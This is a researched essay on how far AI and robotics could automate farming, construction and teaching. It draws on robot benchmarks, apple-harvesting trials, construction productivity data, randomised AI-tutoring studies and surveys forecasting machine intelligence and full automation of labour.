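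Robots find unfamiliar tasks much harder. *RoboCasa365* (2026) trained several models on 300 simulated household tasks, then tested them on unfamiliar tasks with several steps. The best model succeeded 4.4% of the time. Longer tasks are harder because errors compound. A robot that does each step correctly 80% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish a five-step task 33% of the time and a ten-step task 11%.

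*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a cheap tabletop test that other laboratories can copy, which makes it a better check on developers' claims. The study covered seven models in more than 800 trials. One of them, a relatively simple method called ACT, succeeded in 18% of trials under familiar conditions and 8% under unfamiliar ones, and never stacked the blocks. ACT is well behind the best systems, so its results are weak evidence of how good robots can be, but they show how much performance can drop when conditions change.

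A slower robot can still produce more than a person if it keeps working. The soldering robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* took longer than a person on each motor, but the researchers projected that it would pull ahead about an hour into an eight-hour shift because people take breaks. However, somebody still had to load and remove parts every 12 to 15 minutes, and the robot did one job at one fixed station.

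How long a robot can work before it needs help is harder to establish. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) records a run in which 96 robots made 9,834 attempts and had 30 faults, about one per 328 attempts. If each attempt took a minute, that would be one fault every five and a half hours of work. These faults do not include ordinary failures at the task, and some robots failed at most of their attempts.

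*Habilis-β* (2026) uses a more direct measure, the number of times a person has to step in while a robot works continuously, typically for an hour. An hour without help is too short to show that a robot can be left alone, because a robot that needs help every 20 minutes on average would still get through the hour without it about 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95% confidence that a robot averages at least eight hours between interventions would take 24 hours of work without one.

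These results fall far short of the more ambitious company claims. Brooks quotes Tesla's chief executive as saying that its humanoid robot could generate $30 trillion in revenue. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace people at manual work within decades. Brooks has a commercial interest too, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes for the same investors. His prediction seems too confident given how quickly the software has improved, but none of the tests above shows a robot doing a varied manual job for a full day without help.

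### How machines already replaced most farm workers

Farming is the clearest precedent for automating a whole industry. About 40% of American workers worked in agriculture in 1900, compared with 1.4% now, while farm output has roughly tripled since the late 1940s. Tractors replaced horses and the people who looked after them, combine harvesters cut and threshed grain in one pass, and herbicides replaced much of the hoeing.

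Farm mechanization didn't require anything like human-level AI. Machines spread fastest where they could treat every plant alike. A combine can cut every stalk in a wheat field the same way, because the stalks ripen together and rough handling doesn't hurt the grain.

When a crop didn't suit machines, farmers often changed the crop. In the 1960s, engineers and plant breeders at the University of California developed a tomato harvester along with a tougher tomato that ripened all at once. Nearly all of California's canning-tomato growers switched to machines within the decade. Workers still picked tomatoes for the fresh market by hand, because shoppers won't buy bruised ones.

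Apples for cider are also easier to harvest by machine than apples sold fresh. Washington State University (2026) reports that a machine harvested cider apples in an average of 5.3 seconds per tree, compared with 229 seconds by hand. It dropped 9% of the fruit and left another 9% on the tree, but still collected about 35 times as much fruit per second as a person. Bruising matters little for cider, but it would make the apples unfit for supermarkets.

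### Tractors, weeds, cows and carcasses

Farm machines have since taken over more of the work that needs sight or judgement, though unevenly. Tractors have steered themselves by satellite for years, with a driver in the cab to watch for obstacles and clogged equipment. In 2022 John Deere announced a tractor that could till a field with nobody on board. A field is one of the easier places for a driverless vehicle, since it has little traffic and the tractor can stop when something looks wrong. Better AI should help with most of the remaining tasks, such as recognising that a plough is dragging a root.

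Weeding suits machines because a weeding machine can destroy the plants it targets. Some machines find weeds with cameras and then spray them, hoe them or burn them with a laser. Mistakes are usually minor, since the farmer can send the machine round again for missed weeds, and hitting a carrot by mistake destroys only that carrot.

Dutch farmers began using commercial milking robots in 1992, though attaching cups to a live animal seems a much harder task for a robot. The cow walks into a stall for feed, a tag identifies it, and an arm finds the teats with a camera or laser. The stall makes the job nearly the same each time, and breeders now favour udders that suit the machine. A person still has to look after a sick cow or repair the robot at night.

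Meat processing is easier to automate when the animals are similar in size and shape. Chickens of one breed and age are nearly identical, so machines can gut them at high speed. Cattle vary more, and skilled cutters find the bone partly by feel. Some lamb plants in New Zealand use X-rays to guide the saws. More capable AI could extend automated cutting to beef if sensors can find the bone, but a plant would also need machines that withstand fat, cold and daily washing with hot water.

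### Apple picking in detail

Picking fresh fruit is a better test of the automation claim, because each fruit hangs in a different place and bruises easily. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a robot in two commercial orchards in Washington State in October 2025. The robot has two arms, one above the other, that each push a soft suction cup onto an apple and twist the fruit off. A person drove the tractor that pulled the robot and lined the robot up with each tree.

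The team counted 1,738 attempts and left out stops where they were still adjusting the system, which may have flattered the results. The robot succeeded 80.0% of the time, and one arm took an average of 7.53 seconds per attempt. The time per apple actually picked is therefore

7.53 / 0.80 ≈ 9.4 seconds

for one arm, or 4.7 seconds if both arms stay busy. They may not. The *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025) trial, by the same group, found that an earlier robot averaged 8.29 seconds per attempt with one arm and 5.97 with two, when perfect sharing would have taken 4.15. If the new robot lost as much time, it would need 6.8 seconds per picked apple. Its arms share the work better, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

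Two sources give human picking speeds for comparison. *Economic viability of robotic fruit harvesters to reduce large seasonal labor demands* (Charlton, Devadoss and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of 1.5 hours to fill a bin of about 2,100 apples by hand, or 2.6 seconds per apple. *Pacing platform pickers* (Good Fruit Grower) reports that workers on moving platforms picked between 0.59 and 0.73 apples a second, although researchers watched only two crews for a few days.

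| Picker | Seconds per picked apple |
| --- | --- |
| One robot arm | 9.4 |
| Two arms that lose as much time as on the earlier robot | 6.8 |
| Two arms that are always busy | 4.7 |
| Two arms that are always busy and never miss | 3.8 |
| Person, at the rate Charlton and colleagues use | 2.6 |
| Person on a platform, in a short observation | 1.4–1.7 |

The fourth row shows that even with perfect aim, the same robot would be slower than a person. Its arms already moved at 95% of their maximum capacity, and each attempt included one second for the suction cup to form a seal. An AGI might plan shorter movements, but the robot would mainly need more arms to match a person. Four arms working at the measured rate would be enough if they didn't obstruct each other.

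A robot can also work longer hours than a person. *A Strawberry Harvesting Tool with Minimal Footprint* (2025) compares a person, who can pick a strawberry in as little as 1.2 seconds but for no more than four hours, with a robot that takes six seconds but works for 20 hours. Both pick 12,000 strawberries. By the same reasoning, a two-arm apple robot would pick about 15,300 apples in 20 hours at 4.7 seconds each, or 10,600 at 6.8 seconds, compared with 11,200 for a person in eight hours. Zhu and colleagues had to shade their camera from direct sunlight, so working at night may suit their robot.

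Robotic picking can also damage the fruit. In a separate trial in Michigan, 91.2% of the robot's apples kept the top grade, compared with 98.0% of apples that people picked and then passed through the same handling equipment. The robot did as well as people with EverCrisp apples but clearly worse with Pink Ladies. After a month in cold storage, 12% to 19% of the robot's apples from one Washington orchard had puncture wounds, compared with 6.5% of hand-picked apples, and about a third of the robot's apples had lost their stems.

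### Whether growers would buy a picking robot

Charlton and colleagues calculate how much a grower could pay for a robot and still make the same profit as with hand picking. The robot in their calculation has nine arms, and each arm takes five seconds to pick an apple. It picks 60% of the crop, and people pick the rest. The share of fruit good enough to sell fresh is five percentage points lower than with hand picking. One worker looks after two robots.

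On these assumptions, the robot saves $1,148 an acre in picking costs but reduces revenue by $999, mostly because of damaged fruit. Other, smaller savings and costs bring the grower's net gain to $248 an acre. A robot that covered 40.5 acres a year for ten years would be worth buying at up to $79,046. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Highest price worth paying |
| --- | --- |
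| None | $79,046 |
| Each arm takes three seconds per apple instead of five | $155,281 |
| Extra damage falls from five points to one | $224,317 |
| Wages rise by 25% | $179,734 |
| One worker looks after three robots instead of two | $103,002 |
| Each robot needs its own worker | $7,190 |

Gentler handling is worth more to the grower than faster picking. As the last row shows, a robot that fails so often that it needs constant supervision is worth hardly anything, even if it picks as well as the others. More capable AI could largely solve this problem by letting the robot recover from failures without human help.

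The model's assumption about picking speed favors the robot, since an arm in the Washington trial took nearly twice as long per picked apple. The six-week payback in Binder's example wouldn't apply here because the model's harvest season lasts 90 days, and the robot would earn nothing for the rest of the year unless it could also prune and thin trees. Charlton and colleagues wrote that nobody was selling an apple-picking robot commercially yet.

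Progress has been steady but not explosive. *Recognition and Localization Methods for Vision-Based Fruit Picking Robots* cites a review of 50 harvesting robots, which averaged a 66% success rate and a 33-second cycle as of 2014. The apple robot's picking time with one arm fell by 9% between its last two trials. If that happened every year, a robot with both arms in constant use would match the 2.6-second figure in about six years. Renfu Lu, one of the researchers, told FreshFruitPortal (*USDA's next-gen apple robot targets 80 percent picking rate*) that the team hopes to reach two to three seconds per apple, but he was counting on the shape of the trees as well as AI.

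### Whether better AI or a better orchard matters more

Robots have trouble picking fruit hidden behind leaves, and both better perception and better pruning could help. *CLASP* (Xia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites an apple-picking robot whose success rate fell from 82.4% in a well-pruned orchard to 65.2% in a dense one, with the same detection software. A more intelligent robot might push a branch aside to look behind it, as a person does. Growers can also solve much of the problem by training trees into a flat wall of fruit, but replanting an orchard takes years.

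Xia and colleagues built a robot that picks ripe blueberries without having to identify each berry. Ripe and unripe blueberries grow in the same cluster, and machines that harvest them by shaking the bush leave 16% to 26% of the berries badly bruised. The robot's gripper has two soft rolling bands that pull just hard enough to detach ripe berries and leave the others. In field trials it grasped 23 of 25 clusters, which is a small sample, and its parts cost $3,326.

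Current general methods do poorly at this kind of work. *HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026) compared several ways of controlling a picking robot on a mock tree with artificial fruit. Three standard robot-learning methods reached the chosen fruit in 76% to 84% of attempts but never picked it successfully. A version designed for the job succeeded in 88% of attempts and took 21.5 seconds per attempt. An AGI that could learn the job as a new farmworker does would not need specialists to adapt it to each crop, which may be the largest gain that better AI could bring to farming.

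Better AI could replace tractor drivers and the people who supervise harvesting robots. It could also help the robots find more hidden fruit and adapt to new crops. By itself, it would not speed up the suction that robots use to pick apples, make apples less easily bruised or lengthen the harvest season. It also would not make machines worth buying where farm labour is very cheap.

Researchers could test how much of the gap is due to software by keeping the 2025 apple robot and replacing only its controller. If seconds per picked apple fell towards 3.8 and damage fell too, software was a large part of the problem. If they hardly changed, the arms, cups and trees matter more. For the industry as a whole, the key measure is hours of paid labour per tonne of fresh fruit on ordinary farms, including time spent supervising and repairing the machines. A steep fall across several crops would show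 that automation had reached work that people still did after a century of farm machinery.

### Why construction productivity has stagnated

Farming became much more productive before AI, but American construction did not. According to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, output per worker more than tripled across the American economy between 1948 and 2023. In construction, it was about the same in 2023 as in 1948 and has been falling since the 1970s.

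Measurement error could explain part of construction's weak measured productivity growth. Statisticians estimate output by dividing spending on buildings by an index of building prices. Suppose spending per worker and the index both triple, so measured output per worker stays flat. If the price of a comparable house only doubled, and the rest of the increase paid for better insulation and wiring, output per worker actually rose by 50%. But the index would have had to overstate inflation by about 1.5 percentage points a year for 75 years to hide a threefold rise in productivity. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2023) conclude that measurement error is probably not the only cause.

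They found two other signs of trouble. Builders now get less output from the same amount of materials than they used to. In most industries, more productive firms and places grow at the expense of others, but states with more productive construction sectors haven't gained a larger share of American building. If anything, their share has fallen. Unlike a car factory, which can sell to the whole country, a house-builder can't easily ship houses to another state.

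Land-use rules may make this worse. If a town allows only a few houses at a time, each with its own approval, builders stay small and have little reason to buy expensive machines. This explanation is plausible but can't easily account for the whole decline, because large road and office projects also have long delays and high costs.

Measured output per worker in construction hasn't risen since 1948, even though builders have adopted nail guns, laser levels, factory-made roof trusses and computer-aided design. That is a reason for caution about predicting that a better tool will transform the industry. However, all of these tools help a worker who remains on the site. A robot that did the whole job would replace that worker, and the productivity figures are not evidence that such a robot can't be built.

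### Robots on building sites

Digging is probably the closest to automation. Many excavators already use satellite positioning to guide the bucket to the right depth, and mining companies in Western Australia have run driverless trucks since 2008. Digging on a housing plot is harder to automate than work in a mine, which has one owner, keeps out the public and operates for decades. The plot may need only a few days of digging, next to a pavement and above unmapped pipes.

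Layout, which means marking where walls and pipes will go, also suits machines. A small wheeled robot can print the plan on a concrete floor. The surface is flat, nothing needs lifting, and somebody can correct a wrong line before anyone builds from it. But the robot can only be as accurate as the digital plan, and a renovation may not have one.

Bricklaying machines have existed for decades. Some lay ordinary bricks and mortar along a straight wall, while a mason handles the corners and finishes the joints. Others glue large blocks together instead of using mortar. Machines can also spray filler over the joints in drywall, the boards that cover most American interior walls, and sand it smooth. Hanging the boards is harder to automate, because they are heavy and awkward and the frame behind them is rarely perfectly square.

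A manufacturer's claim about how fast such a machine works can be true but misleading if it leaves out setup time. For example, a bricklaying robot might work four times as fast as a crew but take four hours to deliver, position and calibrate.

| Job | Crew | Robot, including set-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small wall | 3 hours | 4.75 hours |
| Large wall | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| Five large walls on one site | 40 hours | 14 hours |

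The robot is slower on the small job but nearly three times as fast on the big one. This is less of a problem for farm robots, since an orchard has thousands of similar trees in rows. A fair site trial would count every hour people spend on the wall, from unloading the robot to fixing its mistakes, and would let someone other than the robot's maker choose the wall.

### Why building sites are hard to automate

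A construction site changes as the work proceeds. A robot that has learned the layout of a ground floor may find scaffolding, wet concrete and a stack of pipes there the next day. *Physical AI* (2026) lists such changes among the main challenges for robots, along with camera images that can show an object's shape but leave its weight and friction uncertain. People can't be sure of these by sight either, so they push the object to find out.

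The way builders divide the work also makes construction harder to automate. A typical house-builder hires separate firms for foundations, framing, plumbing, wiring, drywall and roofing. If the framers took more care to make walls exactly square, a drywall robot could work much faster, but the framing firm would pay for the extra care and the drywall firm would get the benefit. A single company that did everything could accept the higher framing cost in exchange for faster drywall work, and it could also use one set of robots for several jobs.

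Moving the work into a factory would avoid many of these problems, because the surroundings stay the same while the building moves. Katerra, an American company that raised more than $1 billion to build this way, went bankrupt in 2021. Its failure shows that money and software aren't always enough, though one failure doesn't show that the idea is wrong. A factory owner has to keep paying for machines when demand for houses falls, whereas a traditional builder can stop hiring subcontractors.

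Permits and inspections mostly affect how quickly a building goes up. An electrician's work often has to stay visible until an inspector approves it, which delays the drywall. If a house takes 200 days to build, and 60 of those are spent on permits, inspections and waiting for concrete to harden, robots that worked twice as fast would finish it in 130 days. Infinitely fast robots would still need 60 days, but that waiting would create no work for bricklayers.

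Liability could keep people on construction sites for longer. If a robot installs a pipe badly and it leaks inside a wall eight years later, the owner needs to know who will pay. Insurers base their prices on past claims, and a new construction method has none. An AGI could inspect every joint and keep a complete record, which might make a robot's work easier to insure than a person's. But until enough robot-built buildings had been standing for years, many insurers would probably want a licensed human to approve the work.

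| Obstacle | Would better AI remove it? |
| --- | --- |
| The site doesn't match the drawings | Mostly, if sensors can detect the difference |
| Machines take a long time to set up | Partly: they could calibrate themselves, but would still need transport |
| Separate firms have separate interests | Not directly, though an AI-run company might do all the work itself |
| Robot hands wear out or can't feel | Not directly |
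| Permits and inspections cause delays | Only the part that is paperwork |
| Nobody knows how long the work will last | Only partly, through better inspection and records |
| Concrete needs time to harden | No |

Several of these obstacles would be weaker for a new company that owned its robots, used no subcontractors and built many similar houses on one large plot. Human-level AI would probably automate this kind of construction first. Repairs and renovations would come much later, because old houses vary and people are often living in them.

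The most useful measurement would be the total hours of human labour in a finished house, including factory work and time spent moving and supervising robots. Researchers would need to compare houses of similar size and quality over several years, and include small builders as well as showcase projects. If hours per house fell by half on large new estates but stayed the same on renovations, changing site conditions would be the main obstacle. If hours stayed the same everywhere, even though robots could do each trade's work reliably in independent trials, the problem would be how the industry is organised. If robots failed those trials even when a skilled person controlled them remotely, builders would need better machines before better AI could help much.

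## Teaching

Teaching depends less on physical skill than farming or construction. Researchers have run many randomised trials of AI in teaching, in which they pick at random which students get an AI tutor.

### The parts of the job

| Part of a teacher's job | Have randomised trials tested AI at it? |
| --- | --- |
| Explaining a topic | Yes |
| Setting practice and giving feedback | Yes, more than anything else |
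| Assessment | Partly: AI tutors mark practice questions, but people set the exams |
| Motivation | Indirectly, by recording how much students use the AI |
| Supervising and caring for children | No |
| Certification, or vouching for what a student knows | No |

Teaching five-year-olds involves childcare all day, unlike lecturing at a university, which involves almost none. The youngest students in the trials below were about eight, so they don't cover the first years of school.

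### What a gain is compared with

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) compared AI tutors with human ones. In summer 2026, 2,383 people, mostly young adults, took a practice version of part of the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Afterwards they took a second test without help.

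The AI tutors' results look very different depending on the comparison. The first row below is an estimate from the study's cost figures.

| AI tutoring compared with | Difference in score, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The same people before the lesson | About +15 |
| People who got no tutoring | +6.2 |
| People who got a human tutor | −0.6 |

People who only watched the videos improved by about nine points, perhaps because everyone had five minutes to review their mistakes and had seen the format once. The AI tutors account for only the other six points, or one to two more correct answers out of 27. That gain shows AI tutoring is better than none. Only the last row bears on whether an AI could replace a human tutor. The difference there was too small to matter, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.2 to +1.0.

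The cheapest AI tutor, Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost about 7 cents a session, compared with $75 for a human tutor. But the results for verbal questions alone were inconclusive, and nobody checked what people remembered a month later. No group worked through practice problems alone, so it isn't clear how much the conversation with the AI helped. Handshake AI, the company behind the study, also paid for it.

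In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared a tutor built on GPT-4 with a well-run physics class. In autumn 2023, 194 students had one lesson of each kind, in random order. They learned about twice as much from the AI, as measured immediately after each lesson. But the teachers had given the AI the feedback notes they had written for the class, so their expertise was part of both lessons. The researchers suggested using AI to introduce a topic, which would free "precious class time" for harder work, according to Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course* (2024).

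*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports a World Bank trial in Nigeria of an after-school English programme that used Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4. After six weeks, students offered the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than students offered no extra lessons (a standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are). But teachers guided each of the programme's 12 sessions, and extra lessons with the same teachers and no AI might have helped too.

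### Why practice scores and exam scores can move in opposite directions

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish secondary school got different kinds of help with maths practice in autumn 2023. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on an exam taken without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints but withheld answers solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI, but did no better than them on the exam, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

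When students practise with AI, their scores measure what they and the AI can do together, so it takes an unaided exam to measure what they have learned. Suppose a student works through ten equations alone and gets five right. With a chatbot, she copies six answers, works out the other four, and gets nine right. Her score nearly doubles, but she practises less than half as much. She may not notice the problem. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI in the trial were too optimistic about their learning.

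Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI, mostly GPT-4o from 2024, scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most had asked the AI to explain things. The gains faded for students who had the AI write the essay, but there were probably fewer than ten of them, and they chose to use it that way.

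Over longer periods, students have more chances to take the easy option. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records of millions of exercises on a commercial learning platform and concludes that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. It wasn't a randomised trial, so its evidence is weaker than Bastani and colleagues', but it covers nearly three years.

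### Trials in ordinary lessons

The longest trial took place in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The students were behind in maths and already had daily small-group sessions with an adult. Over a school year, the programme raised their scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations compared with the usual sessions, many of which also used practice software.

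Khanmigo may have contributed little even to that. Khan Academy without an AI tutor seems to produce similar gains per hour of practice. The median student sent Khanmigo no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Many messages were one-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but students didn't use it noticeably more.

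The programme still looks like good value. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that it costs about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. The software achieved roughly a quarter of that gain for less than 1% of the price. But a school that dismissed its tutors to save money would lose most of the gain from tutoring.

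*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI, reports better results from a trial in Sierra Leone. Teachers in 24 of 48 classes used Google's Gemini in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, with two students sharing each device. Their students finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead of those who had ordinary lessons. That gain would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th, while the gain in Tennessee would move one to about the 53rd.

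Google also converts the gain into 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. That sounds far more impressive because the conversion assumes that students in poorer countries normally progress by only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. Jaiyeola's *AI seen reducing students' two-year work to six weeks* reports that Nigerian students progressed by up to two years in six weeks. That claim came from the same kind of conversion, and the students did not cover two years of the curriculum in their 12 sessions.

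Students who were already good at maths benefited most in Sierra Leone. The estimates imply that a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations, close to the result in Tennessee. The Google team called the teachers' contributions "as essential" as Gemini's.

Gains were similar when university teachers designed the AI tools themselves. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned classes to get such tools immediately or a term later. The teachers built practice tutors, coaching programs and role-plays with simulated business clients. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, although the true effect could plausibly be close to zero or twice as large. Some teachers said fewer students came to their office hours, so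 AI may have taken over part of the job. But it also gave teachers new work designing the tools and continually correcting them.

### AI that works through a human tutor

Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British maths platform, tested an AI that drafted messages for human tutors to approve or rewrite. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports results for 165 students aged 13 to 15. After help from the supervised AI, students correctly answered the first question on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a written hint. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4.

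The AI made only five factual errors in 3,617 messages, but the tutors changed about a quarter of its messages, most often because it kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. They also changed its tone. One tutor liked to greet students she had helped before, which the AI couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions. Keeping such a record would fix that. Judging when a 13-year-old has lost patience is harder, though an AGI as perceptive as a typical person should be able to do it.

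Tutor CoPilot is an AI tool that gives human tutors suggestions that the student never sees. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested it with 783 tutors and about 1,000 American children. Children whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson, and the gain was 9 points for children with the lowest-rated tutors. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. If AI makes weaker tutors nearly as good as strong ones, schools may switch to cheaper staff long before they stop employing human tutors.

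The next table shows how much work people still did in the groups that had AI.

| Trial | AI | Length | Comparison group | What people did in the AI group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 13 tutors, 2026 | One hour | Human tutor, or no tutoring | Set the tests |
| *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* | GPT-4, 2023 | One lesson each way | Class with active learning | Prepared the lesson and taught the rest of the course |
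| De Simone and colleagues | Copilot with GPT-4 | Six weeks | No extra sessions | Guided every session |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | Four 90-minute sessions | Practice without AI | Taught the topic |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mostly GPT-4o | 35 minutes | Same task without AI | Set the task and supervised |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khanmigo, 2024–26 | Two school years | Usual remedial sessions | Led the small groups |
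| *Teaching with Gemini* | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Eight weeks | Ordinary lessons | Planned and led the lessons |
| Li and colleagues | Teachers' own tools, 2025–26 | One term | Same kind of course without the tools | Designed the tools and taught |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | LearnLM, 2025 | About two months | Human tutor, or written hints | Checked every message |
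| Wang and colleagues | Tutor CoPilot, 2024 | Seven weeks | Tutors without it | Taught every session |

Only Northcutt and colleagues left the teaching entirely to AI, and they did so for one hour with adult volunteers. None of these trials tested whether a school could operate without teachers.

### Whether better AI would teach better

Several of these trials used models that are now two or three years old, but there is little sign so far that current ones get much better results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no significant difference between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used the more capable ChatGPT-4. It suggests that this is because the lessons rarely needed the newer model's abilities. In the GRE trial, a session with GPT-5.5 Pro cost over 300 times as much as one with Gemma, yet Gemma's results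 were equivalent to a human tutor's.

Making an AI better at mathematics won't help a student who doesn't ask it anything. Human encouragement doesn't always help either. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial in American elementary schools where human tutors got children to use a reading program more, but the children's reading didn't improve.

An AGI might still do much better than these systems. It could notice that a student looked confused, offer help before being asked, and remember what had worked last month. The trials are not evidence against this, because their AI tutors mostly waited for students to type.

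### Schools that say they run on AI

Alpha School, a private network that began in Texas, is the best-known school said to run on AI. Its students spend about two hours a day learning academic subjects from software that adapts to their progress, and the rest of the school day on projects and workshops. The adults, called "guides", don't lecture on school subjects. They help students set goals, encourage them, keep them safe and run the workshops. Alpha has automated most of the explaining, practice and routine assessment, but people still motivate the students and do all of the childcare.

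Alpha claims that its students learn about twice as fast as others, based on its own analysis of test scores rather than an independent trial. Families who pay high fees for an experimental school differ from other families, and their children might have progressed quickly anywhere. Alpha also rewards students for finishing their work, and a conventional school with small groups and the same rewards might do well too. If an Alpha-style school admitted students by lottery, researchers could compare applicants who won places with those who didn't, because both groups would come from equally keen families.

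### Whether people will go on wanting human teachers

Even if AI taught as well as people, families might refuse to give up human teachers. A child may work harder for an adult whose opinion matters to them, and parents may want someone at school who knows their child. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, a 2022 trial of simulated surgery, 22 of the 23 medical students who learned from an AI tutor said they would prefer both AI and an expert. One preferred AI alone, and nobody preferred the expert alone.

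Only about 3% of the people who signed up for Harvard and MIT's free online courses in 2017–18 finished, compared with 46% of those who had paid for a certificate. Free online courses are often cited as evidence that good explanations aren't enough, but many people sign up out of curiosity and never intend to finish, and those who pay are more committed from the start. Commitment seems to matter a great deal, but these figures aren't evidence that it has to come from a human teacher.

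School closures during the pandemic are better evidence, because they affected nearly every child. Dutch schools closed for about eight weeks in 2020. Most homes had fast internet and teachers kept setting work, yet students made little or no progress at home, judging by national test scores. Children with less educated parents fell furthest behind. Students still had remote teachers, but they had lost the classroom, the routine and an adult who could see whether they were working. That supports keeping adults in schools, though not necessarily adults who know the subjects being taught. The closures were also sudden and stressful, and the software of 2020 couldn't hold a conversation.

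The usual reply, which Cunningham also makes, is that preferences change with price and quality. Baumol's cost disease would make human teachers ever more expensive compared with AI. A parent who would pay 10% more for a human teacher might not pay ten times as much. But families who become richer often spend the money on smaller classes, which means more teachers per child. The government pays for most children's schooling, so voters and finance ministers will have as much influence as parents.

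The savings depend mostly on the cost of supervision. Suppose a school has 300 students and spends $1.4 million a year on 20 teachers, at $70,000 each. At Gemma's price in the GRE trial, four hours of AI tutoring a day for 180 days would cost about $48 per student, or $14,500 for the whole school, not counting computers. If the school still needs 20 adults on the same pay to look after the children, it saves nothing. If ten supervisors paid $40,000 each are enough, it saves about $1 million a year. Teaching jobs could then largely disappear, though the school would still employ adults to supervise.

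### A trial that would test replacement

A direct test would randomly assign whole classes to one of three groups for at least a full school year. The first group would keep its teachers. In the second, AI would explain the material and set and mark the practice, while an adult who was not a teacher kept order and looked after the children. The third would also have an adult who was not a teacher, but would use ordinary practice software without AI, to show whether the AI added anything. All the groups would spend the same number of hours in class.

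Independent examiners would test the students without AI at the end of the year and again a year later. The researchers would also record attendance, bullying, students' wellbeing and how many families asked to leave. They would have to watch the supervisors closely, because supervisors would probably start teaching when they saw a child stuck on a problem.

The trial would need to be large. The Sierra Leone trial, with 48 classes, measured its effect to within about 0.23 standard deviations either way. Narrowing that margin to 0.1 would take about five times as many classes, or 250. If the AI and the teachers did equally well, this would be precise enough to rule out a serious loss. The third group would add another 125 classes.

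Few parents would let their children go a year without a teacher to test AI, so researchers could start in schools that can't find a qualified maths teacher, where students have less to lose. Success there would matter to millions of children, but it would only show that AI is better than having no qualified teacher. Some schools with good teachers would have to take part to test whether AI can replace them.

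## What forecasters expect, and how past forecasts fared

Claims about when AI will take over work such as teaching and house-building rest mostly on forecasts, because no controlled trial has run a school without teachers for a year and nobody has measured how much labour robots save across ordinary house-building. Researchers get these forecasts by surveying AI experts, paying people with a good forecasting record, or extending trends in test results.

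### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, asking some about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and others about full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

In all four surveys in the series, researchers put FAOL decades later than HLMI. The order is even odder than the gap. Occupations are made of tasks, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

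| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey series, collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. About 10% of the researchers it contacted replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

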